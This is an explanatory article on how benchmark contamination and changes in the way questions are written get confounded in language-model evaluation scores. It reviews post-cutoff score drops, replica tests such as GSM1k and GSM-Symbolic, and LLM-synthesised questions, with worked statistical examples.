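# Benchmark contamination and question-generation method: how they are confounded in AI evaluation

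## How exposure and question design get mixed in one score

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most benchmarks today test large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, much of it from the web. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into three parts: the prompts given to a model, the expected outputs, and a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with the expected ones. A typical example is GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, 1,319 of them for testing, and a model's score is the percentage of test problems it gets right.

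A higher benchmark score often reflects a more capable model, but scores can also change because the questions, or the documents behind them, were in the model's training data. They can also change because newer questions were written by a different method that made them harder or easier than the old ones. Evaluators often change both exposure and method at once by copying their old questions from public pages and having a language model write the new ones. A score gap between the two sets then has at least two possible causes, which can't be separated using the scores alone.

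### Training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer added nothing to its training data. Developers usually state it only to the month. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for a model released on September 1, 2026.

A single cutoff month, even a correct one, simplifies what a model knows. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes the training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first was July 2025 and the second January 2025. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models on successive versions of the same material and found that the effective cutoff differs between sources in the training data and is often far from the date the developer reports. Outsiders can also estimate a cutoff by finding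 where a model's knowledge of dated events drops off, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) does. Grok-4, for example, performed well on events from 2021 through late 2024, after which its refusals rose sharply. Sorting questions into "before" and "after" the cutoff therefore involves some guesswork near the boundary.

### What counts as contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. With a language model, the evaluator also cannot find out what was in the training data.

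"Close equivalents" needs a rule, and Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) leave the choice of rule to the researcher in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* They define a model as having seen a question *x* if its training data contain some item *x′* for which *b*(*x*, *x′*) = 1. The function *b* returns 1 when two items count as the same and 0 otherwise. A strict *b* accepts only exact copies, a looser one also accepts paraphrases, and a very loose one also accepts semantic duplicates, which convey the same solution in different words.

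Researchers disagree about how broadly to define contamination. Chen and colleagues still count a training item as contamination when the only difference in the test version is an added opening line such as "You are a helpful code assistant for Python", though they note that others dispute this. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count any leak that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. They exclude general language ability, practice on the same kind of task, and exposure to test inputs without the answers, though all three can also raise a score.

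Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct contamination, where the test item itself was in the training data, from derivative contamination, where only the source document was. Their example of the derivative kind is a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. Nobody leaked the questions, but the reports were already on the web. The distinction is important for questions that a language model writes. Here, "exposure" covers both cases and means that the question or its source document was in the model's training data.

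Exposure alone does not determine how much contamination inflates a score. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), leaked items, paraphrases, source documents and later discussions of the benchmark all raise scores, but by different mechanisms and to different degrees. A model can even memorise a test item without using that memory to answer it.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on the test questions is to search its training data for them. Few people can do this because developers often keep the data secret, which Chen and colleagues attribute to privacy and commercial concerns. Fu and colleagues looked at the top ten models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of their training corpora had been disclosed, let alone released. A year later, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies in *The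 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and concluded that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its evaluations.

Researchers usually can't check what a model was trained on, even when anyone can download it. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test of Time* that the developers of most downloadable models, including DeepSeek and Llama, release the weights (the numbers that training produces) but not the training data. For an experiment that needed proof of exposure, they had to use OLMo 2, a smaller model with a public training set.

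Outsiders therefore use substitutes for the training data, and *BenchMarker* (2026) uses the web. The tool sends a question and its answer to a search service, and a language model judges whether the item appears in the results exactly or almost exactly. By design, the tool ignores pages that contain only the underlying knowledge, so it does not look for derivative contamination.

The other common substitute is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, since it cannot have trained on questions that first appeared later. A lower score on the later questions is called a post-cutoff drop. This comparison is appealing largely because it needs no access to training data, but it requires the two sets of questions to be alike in every other respect.

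### Six ways to make a question

They often are not alike, because evaluators have several question-generation methods to choose from.

- A *verbatim question* comes word for word from a public source. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming-contest problems, includes one that asks the solver to "find two numbers in an array that add up to a target sum".
- A *cloze question* is a passage with words blanked out, which the model must fill in. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues blanked five terms in the abstract of each paper they used. One abstract from mathematical physics mentions a sampling scheme "based on the [blank] insertion algorithm". The missing name is almost certainly Berele, and it stands in plain view in the abstract's next sentence, so a model could fill that blank without ever having seen the paper.
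- A *human-written question* can imitate an old test. One GSM8K problem has James writing a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week and asks for his yearly total of pages. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a lookalike test called GSM1k. In one of its problems Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would bring a profit of $24.
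- A *template* turns names and numbers into variables. James's problem becomes: a person writes a *p*-page letter to each of *f* friends *t* times a week, so how many pages is that in a year? A program then draws new values for each variable.
- A *rewritten question* is an existing question that a language model has reworded so that the same solution still applies. The LiveCodeBench problem above turned into a request to "identify two weights whose combined total matches a specified target value".
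- A *synthesised question* is a new one that a language model writes from a source document. From a 2024 paper on random processes, a model produced a question about sequences that only rise or only fall between two limits. It asks for a formula for how far along such a sequence one may have to look before finding a stretch of a given length where the terms stay within a distance ε of each other.

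People who write new benchmark questions try to keep the difficulty from shifting. The GSM1k annotators saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote new ones with the same number. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, and language models do worse with large numbers, so the team discarded problems until the answer sizes matched as closely as possible. Even so, the team warns that the two tests are highly similar but not identically distributed. Templates allow tighter control. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 templates from GSM8K problems, kept the numbers close to the original ranges and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. A template for the problem about Lee's shares would need a condition that the profit divides evenly by the number of shares if the answer is to be a whole number of dollars.

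Cloze and synthesised questions have no such built-in match. A cloze question can ask for a missing phrase, while a synthesised question from the same paper can require several steps of mathematics. There is no reason to expect a model to score the same on both, whether or not it was trained on the paper.

### Confounding

Confounding happens when two possible causes vary together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The term has a long history in epidemiology, where Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, describe it as the mixing of an exposure's effects with other, extraneous effects. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chemical affected the workers who handled it. The ideal comparison would be the same workers without the chemical, but nobody can observe that, so the researcher uses a second group instead. If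 the two groups' health would have differed even without the chemical, for instance because one group is older, the estimate includes that difference.

A single score can easily mix two causes, as transparency scores show. The average in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Between the two editions, they rewrote many of the indicators and added companies they had never scored before. The new companies cannot explain the whole drop, because most of the companies in both editions also lost points. But those companies could have lost points because they disclosed less or because the indicators changed.

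For benchmarks, the old questions are the "exposed group". An evaluator wants to know what the model would have scored on them if it had never seen them, but cannot observe that score, so the new questions serve as a stand-in.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model scores 70% on old verbatim questions and 58% on new synthesised ones. Call the unobservable score *x*: what the same model would have got on the old verbatim questions without exposure. The gap of 12 percentage points then splits in two:

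70 − 58 = (70 − *x*) + (*x* − 58)

The first bracket is inflation from contamination, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Any value of *x* satisfies the equation. The gap is all contamination if *x* is 58, and all difficulty if *x* is 70, in which case seeing the old questions didn't raise the model's score. If *x* is 50, contamination added 20 points, but the gap is only 12 because the new questions are 8 points easier. An evaluator who took 12 points as the most contamination could have added would then be wrong.

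To separate the effect of exposure from that of question design, we need the two missing kinds of question, new verbatim ones and old synthesised ones. Adding more old verbatim and new synthesised questions would not help. Suppose the model scores 60% on the new verbatim questions and 62% on the old synthesised ones.

| | Verbatim | Synthesised | Effect of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (before the cutoff) | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
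| New (after the cutoff) | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Effect of exposure | 10 points | 4 points | |

The new verbatim questions use the same generation method as the old ones and differ only in exposure, so we can estimate *x* at about 60. This means 10 points of the original gap come from contamination and 2 from difficulty.

However, the table supports another split. If the evaluator starts from the old verbatim questions and changes the method first, the score drops 8 points, from 70% to 62%. Changing the exposure then lowers it another 4, for the same total of 12. Both splits are correct. Exposure is worth 10 points with verbatim questions and 4 with synthesised ones, so the contamination effect depends on the method. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here its size is 10 − 4 = 6 points. Those 6 points appear only when exposure and verbatim wording are combined, and they are attributed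 to whichever factor the evaluator changes first. There is therefore no single figure for how much contamination inflated the score unless the evaluator specifies the kind of question.

The comparison also depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that an effect can vary between groups on one of these measures and stay constant on the other. If the synthesised questions were much harder, with scores of 35% on old ones and 30% on new ones, exposure would add 5 points on synthesised questions and 10 on verbatim ones, but it would multiply the score on each kind by the same factor, about 1.17.

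This all assumes that the old and new source material is equally hard. Suppose the new contest problems and the new papers were both harder, by enough to lower scores by 5 points under either method. The true effect of exposure would then be 5 points for verbatim questions and −1 for synthesised ones. The interaction would still be 6, because the same 5 points are subtracted from both effects (difference-in-differences relies on a similar cancellation). Difficulty may also differ in practice. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues found that some models did better on questions from papers after their cutoff, and suggested that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which make for easier questions.

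A question's age is only a proxy for whether it was in the model's training data. If only half of the old verbatim questions were in that data, an average benefit of 10 points across all of them would mean an average of 20 points on the half that were.

The estimates also vary by chance. With 400 independent questions in each cell, the standard error of each exposure effect is a little over 3 points, so the 10-point effect would be clearly distinguishable from chance but the 4-point effect would not. The interaction is even harder to estimate precisely because it combines the noise of all four cells. A 6-point interaction needs more than 1,000 questions per cell to reach twice its standard error.

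There are four competing views of what real score gaps mean. The first is that a drop in scores after the cutoff is a sign of contamination. The second is that newly written questions give a clean measurement. The third is that the drop depends on how evaluators make the questions, and the fourth is that the gaps reflect difficulty and the selection of questions. Supporters of these views disagree about whether rewriting a question removes the benefit of having seen it, whether comparing scores before and after the cutoff can separate leakage from skill, and whether rising scores across model generations show rising capability.

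## The view that a score drop after the training cutoff shows contamination

On this view, when a model does worse on questions from after its training cutoff than on similar questions from before it, the drop is evidence that the older questions were in its training data. Memorization is a natural explanation for the difference.

The view is also plausible, because test questions do get into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions) a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some of the models wrote out other test examples, with questions, options and answers, that were not in their input.

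### The cutoff as a natural experiment

The cleanest way to measure contamination would be to train the same model twice, once with the test questions and once without. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, but they can use its training cutoff as a natural experiment. Contest writers don't time their problems around the cutoff, so problems published shortly before and shortly after it should be similar, except that the model could have seen only the earlier ones in training.

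When only one model is tested, its score may drop because the questions became harder around its cutoff date. Testing several models with different cutoffs makes this explanation much less likely. Suppose model A's training data end in March and model B's in September, and both answer the same questions. If the questions became harder in March, both models' scores should drop in March. If A's score drops in March and B's in September, the questions would have to have changed twice, affecting a different model each time. Contamination explains this pattern easily, because B could have trained on the questions from April to September and A could not.

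### Popularity helped only before the cutoff

In March 2023, Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a training cutoff of September 2021. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), reports results for 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it.

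The team also counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. This count is a rough guide to how often the problem, and perhaps its solution, appeared in the training data. They then fitted a regression of the form

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × post-cutoff

where the pass rate is the share of a problem's tests that the model's program passes. The multiplication lets popularity and difficulty have different effects before and after the cutoff.

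Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub presence multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a Codeforces test by 1.045 before the cutoff and by 1.000, meaning no effect, after it. The effect before the cutoff was statistically clear but small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions would have a pass rate of about 55% instead of 50%. On Project Euler, the multiplier before the cutoff was 1.478, and GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so later problems.

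The Codeforces result is better evidence than a drop alone. Harder problems would lower the later scores, but they wouldn't explain why popular problems lost their advantage over obscure ones with the same difficulty rating. The smaller number of later problems doesn't explain it either, since the 95% confidence interval for the later multiplier runs only from 0.986 to 1.014. However, recent problems had less time to collect mentions on GitHub, so the count may measure their popularity less well. The Project Euler result adds little on this point because no later problems were solved, so popularity couldn't predict success.

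Other results from the same study are less clear. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on Codeforces, the multiplier fell only from 1.025 to 1.014, and the confidence intervals overlap. When Roberts and colleagues asked the models to produce a problem's title from its ID, the problem's popularity made no difference to how well they did. When asked for the topic tags that Codeforces attaches to each problem, the models did worse on popular problems. The team suggests that people who copy a problem elsewhere may leave out its tags.

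### Drops at different dates

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo shared a cutoff, so comparing them cannot rule out a change in the questions. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, used 12 models whose training data ended at different times between 2019 and 2022, and 16 text-classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. A dataset could therefore come out after one model's training data ended but before another's did. StrategyQA, for example, was released in 2021, after the data for OpenAI's davinci ended in October 2019 and before the data for Meta's LLaMA ended in August 2022. Their "task contamination" is broader than contamination as defined earlier, because it includes training examples of the same task as well as the test questions.

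The 12 models and 16 datasets gave 192 pairs. The dataset predated the model's training cutoff in 136 of them and came after it in 56. Li and Flanigan checked whether each model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. Models did so more often on datasets that predated their cutoff, and the difference was significant at the 99% level. The pattern held for models with quite different cutoffs, so they concluded that a dataset's date relative to the model's cutoff mattered more than its calendar date. They also found that davinci-002 did better than davinci-001 on datasets from before 2021 but worse on later ones, whereas a general gain in capability should have helped with both.

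To check whether newer datasets were simply harder, they removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K, and trained a baseline model on each remaining task. The baseline's accuracy had almost no relation to the dataset's release year (R² = 0.001). This check is useful but incomplete, because a task that is easy for a model trained on it can still be hard for a model that wasn't, and most of the comparisons concern models that supposedly weren't trained on the tasks.

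Li and Flanigan describe date comparisons as having high recall and low precision, meaning that they usually catch contamination when it exists but can also indicate it when scores differ for other reasons. For more direct evidence, they searched the data used to fine-tune LLaMA into Alpaca and Vicuna. In all five cases where they found more than one example of a task, the fine-tuned model scored 7 to 15 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But where they found no examples, the changes ranged from a 23-point loss to a 24-point gain, so the five cases are weak evidence by themselves.

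*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of scores dropping at different dates for different models. The paper covers 52 models and 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all on the sites LeetCode and AtCoder. DeepSeek's models, released in September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November onwards, which matches its stated cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

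DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model had the largest drop, from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May to about 0% on those from September. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so monthly scores are noisy, but chance would rarely produce a drop that large. Codestral's 8-point drop is less certain, because it is only about two standard errors even if its scores cover all 511 problems and the problems came out at an even rate.

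GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before any of these contests, and its scores didn't change drastically over the year. If LeetCode had suddenly become much harder in September, GPT-4-Turbo's scores should have dropped along with DeepSeek's.

Some other results fit this view less well. The Claude 3 models had a cutoff of August 2023, so some of the problems could have been in their training data, yet Jain and colleagues found no drastic change in their scores either. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder were fairly stable. Perhaps LeetCode solutions circulate more widely, or Anthropic filtered them out. These guesses are reasonable, but they mean a model without a drop may still have trained on the questions.

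### Facts that changed after the cutoff

A new contest problem may reuse an idea that a model has already learned. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, tried to avoid this by asking about facts that changed after a model's cutoff. Their program finds these changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In July 2023, for example, the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The program fills in a fixed template to ask "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" and supplies a Wikipedia article that contains the new answer. It makes questions about earlier changes in the same way, so the question-generation method does not change at the cutoff.

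Most of the 12 models did worse after their cutoffs. Vicuna's score began to fall near its cutoff of September 2022, while GPT-4o-mini's was stable until October 2023 and then declined. In a multiple-choice version with the outdated answer among the options, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5% over the period, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

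The outdated answers are good evidence that the models relied on memory even when the article contained the right answer. They also make the size of the drop harder to interpret. A model's memory matches articles from before the cutoff, which helps it answer, but contradicts later ones, which can mislead it. The drop therefore includes both the loss of help and the new interference, and it could easily be larger than the inflation in the earlier scores. It's also unclear whether the help should be called contamination, because the templates were new and the models had seen only the facts behind the questions, not the questions themselves.

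Some models' scores started to fall before their training cutoffs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because training data contain less about events shortly before the cutoff, since documents about an event continue to appear long after it happens.

### Recent time splits

Researchers still use the comparison as a routine check. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of programming in less common languages, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its training cutoff and 32.8% of those from after it. In Scala, the rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which the study attributes to the small amount of training data in these languages. If the later tasks were just harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, although low scores have less room to fall.

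Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade proofs by three models on a scale from 0 to 7. The 145 problems came from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025. All three models had higher average grades on problems from before their training cutoffs than on later ones.

| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Gap | Gap within competitions |
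|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | June 2024 | 3.02 | 2.59 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 2.73 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The last column, recalculated from the published averages, corrects for a change in the mix of competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had 36 Putnam problems before its cutoff and none after it, and the three models did best overall on the Putnam. The recalculation takes the gap within each competition and weights it by the number of post-cutoff problems. All three gaps shrink, and most of o3's disappears.

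The results also vary greatly between competitions. All three models did worse on later problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, by 0.72 to 1.25 points. On the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, o3 did 1.46 points better after its cutoff, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 2.12 points worse. Both of these post-cutoff averages come from the same six problems from 2025, so two or three unusual proofs could shift either by a point. Ma and colleagues allow for explanations other than contamination, such as poor generalisation to new problems. They based their main analysis on the 29 problems from 2025, which came after all three cutoffs.

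Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, found no sharp break in scores. Their benchmark has 322 programming problems in which the program must send queries to obtain hidden information. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each year, they averaged each model's scores on all problems from that year or later, and looked for a "cliff" as the starting year advanced. The averages changed only gradually.

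The overlap between the averages weakens this as evidence against contamination. If a model solved 60% of the problems from each year from 2021 to 2024 and 40% of those from 2025, with equally many problems a year, its average would fall from 56% to 55%, 53%, 50% and finally 40% as the starting year advanced. The largest drop between averages would be 10 points, although the model's score fell by 20 points between 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues also used the same calendar years for every model instead of each model's own cutoff, which would further blur a drop in the middle of a year.

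### What the inference assumes

An evaluator who reads a post-cutoff drop as contamination must assume that questions from before and after the cutoff are equally difficult. Contests may become harder over time, and official difficulty ratings only partly correct for this because they measure difficulty for people. Research on other ways to detect contamination shows that a difference in dates can easily be mistaken for a difference in exposure. Fu and colleagues discuss methods that use the probability a model assigns to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. Such methods had some success when researchers tested them on Wikipedia pages about events from before and after a model's release, but several did little better than chance when others compared seen and unseen texts from the same collection. The earlier successes may have come from changes in what Wikipedia covered.

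The evaluator also needs to know the cutoff, and the cutoff has to separate seen from unseen questions reasonably well. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on FOMC, one of Li and Flanigan's newer datasets, possibly because its creators had tested those models on it before publishing it and OpenAI then trained on what they had submitted. Errors like these usually make a real contamination effect look smaller, because the model has seen some of the questions counted as unseen.

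Scores can drop after a correctly dated cutoff even if no questions leaked, because models know less about recent events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports that four flagship models fail the before-and-after check on questions that were all resolved after their cutoffs. Using models with different cutoffs doesn't remove this problem, since each model knows less about events near its own cutoff.

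Finally, the way the questions are made must not have changed over time, and using a single source does not ensure this. On Codeforces, the median length of the test inputs shown with each problem rose from 18 characters before September 2021 to 38 afterward, while the median for hidden tests rose only from 21 to 27. Roberts and colleagues noticed the change because the models unexpectedly passed more of the hidden tests than the visible ones on later problems. The wording of the questions matters too. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model transform the LiveCodeBench questions, the same models no longer showed a post-cutoff drop.

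## The view that newly written questions give a clean measurement

An evaluator who suspects that an old test has leaked can replace its questions instead of sorting them by date. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, the gap between the two scores shows how much contamination had inflated the old score. The new questions can come from human writers, templates or a language model working from recent papers.

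### GSM1k, a replica written by people

Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a lookalike of GSM8K, for about $180,000, following the example of a 2019 project that rebuilt the image-recognition test ImageNet. The team barred the writers from using chatbots and told them not to paraphrase the GSM8K problems they saw as examples. A second group of people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this step and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then cut the set to 1,205 problems so that the size of the answers matched GSM8K's.

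The team then checked whether the tests were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people, with 15 minutes for each test, solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K or slightly easier, but with so few people the check could easily miss a difference of 10% either way.

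Zhang and colleagues also tested two control models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are known to be clean on GSM8K because their training data predate it. Both showed almost no gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. GPT-2 could hardly have shown one, since its largest version solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k.

In the published scores from 2024, Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell by 6.3 points and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct by 6.2. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, and such a consistent pattern across whole families is unlikely to be chance. The leading models of the time showed no real drop. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus did 2.2 points better on GSM1k.

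The drops depended on the prompt. With different worked examples and a different answer format, Phi-2's drop shrank to 3.4 points and Llama 3 8B Instruct's to 2.3, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from a 3.1-point gain to a 6.4-point drop. Its GSM8K score also rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, presumably because the scoring program could not read many of its answers in the first format.

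Zhang and colleagues tested whether leaked questions caused the drops by measuring the probability that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, assigned the questions a fairly low probability but fell by 7.2 points. The team suspects that its training on individual solution steps exposed it to GSM8K's solutions without the questions. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

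A score that does not drop is just as hard to interpret. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data of that model alone. The team therefore leans towards the explanation that strong models can solve grade-school problems whether or not they have seen similar ones.

The GSM1k team kept the benchmark private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so evaluators can't assume that it is clean for models trained since then.

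### Templates and larger numbers

Templates make new questions much easier to produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 questions from each of their 100 GSM-Symbolic templates and compared 25 models' scores on these 5,000 questions with the same models' scores on the 100 original questions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, and Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%. GPT-4o barely changed, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions.

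Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on most scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Contamination could explain this, because a memorised answer stays correct when the names change but not when the numbers do. Harder arithmetic could also explain it. Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, lowered GPT-4o's score to 63.1%. Those problems are harder than the originals, so the drop is weak evidence of contamination.

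Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised two objections in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). The first was that GSM-Symbolic's templates use larger numbers than the original problems. One original problem has 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls. Its template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original. Using a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's entire 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. The same calculation gave only 0.8 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, and other templates may have better ranges.

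The second objection was that 100 original questions are too few. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful, because the published table lists the same GSM-Symbolic scores for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B as for their instruction-tuned versions, although each pair's scores on the original questions differ, by 17 and 13 points.

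Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to both objections in a later version of their paper. They checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If each solution takes four calculations and errors are independent, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the score fell by almost 8. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain some of this model's drop, but not most of it.

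On the second point, they accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so variation between versions is itself a sign of poor reasoning. This may be right about reasoning, but it doesn't establish contamination. An erratic model could fail some versions of every problem and still score as well overall on the new versions as on the originals.

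*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) has since narrowed the dispute by retesting 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for which questions share a template. Eight models showed significant drops, before any correction for testing 20 models. The numbers in the new questions were indeed larger overall, and adjusting for this left only four of the eight drops significant. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the team found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. The drops that lost significance could still be real, because 100 templates is a small sample.

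Comparing GSM-Symbolic with GSM1k gives another reason for caution. If both were clean and exactly as hard as GSM8K, they should show roughly the same inflation in any given model's GSM8K score. The table gives the drop from GSM8K, in percentage points, for seven models tested on both.

| Model | Drop on GSM1k | Drop on GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.2 | −0.6 |
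| Phi-3-medium-128k | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two tests give similar results for GPT-4o but not for most of the other models. Some of the disagreement is noise, and the teams used different prompts. But remembering a leaked problem should help a model more with a version of that problem than with an unrelated one, so the drops should be smaller on GSM-Symbolic. They are larger for five of the seven models, most likely because GSM-Symbolic is somewhat harder than the problems it is based on.

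A program can also make questions that no model could have memorised, by changing the rules of arithmetic. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) generates such questions at test time. For example, if "+" secretly means multiplication, 123 + 10 is 1,230. GPT-5 got 19.8% right with no examples to learn the rules from, mostly where the ordinary answer happened to be correct. With 512 examples, it got 87.7% right. But these questions test something different from GSM8K, so comparing the two scores would not show whether contamination had inflated the GSM8K score.

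### Questions made from new papers

Few people can write research-level questions, and their time is expensive. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, had a language model write them from theorems in recent papers, a method that others later used in a larger study. They illustrate the process with papers from May to September 2022:

1. They collected 4,000 mathematics papers and obtained usable source files for 3,922.
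2. They extracted 14,747 theorems from these files.
3. A language model, by default OpenAI's o3-mini, picked out the 407 theorems that have a single exact answer. It rejected inequalities, for instance, because a weaker bound than the one in the paper would also be true.
4. A language model turned these theorems into 401 pairs of questions and answers.
5. A language model removed questions that were easy to guess, or whose answers appeared earlier in the paper. This left 280.

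A model taking the test receives the question and the paper's text up to the theorem, and its answer must match the theorem's exactly. The RealMath team also reviewed the questions by hand and discarded about 6%.

Converting a theorem into a question can introduce mistakes. In the paper's opening example, the theorem gives the number of "shallow" 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations (orderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*) as *n*²/4 + 1 when *n* is even. The question leaves out the word "shallow". When *n* is 4, the formula gives 5, but 6 permutations meet the remaining conditions. The text of the paper may make the intended meaning clear, but a model that took the question literally would lose a mark for a correct answer.

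Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing models' scores on questions from 2022 and 2025 papers. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have trained on the 2022 papers but not the 2025 ones, and all three did better on the 2025 questions. The team thought it unlikely that mathematical research had become easier. They suggested that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs and were more familiar with current topics.

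There is little evidence for either explanation. The result shows that any benefit from having seen the older papers was too small to outweigh whatever made the newer questions easier, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. Testing a model trained on both sets of papers would have helped to settle this, because if it also did better on the 2025 questions, they would probably just be easier.

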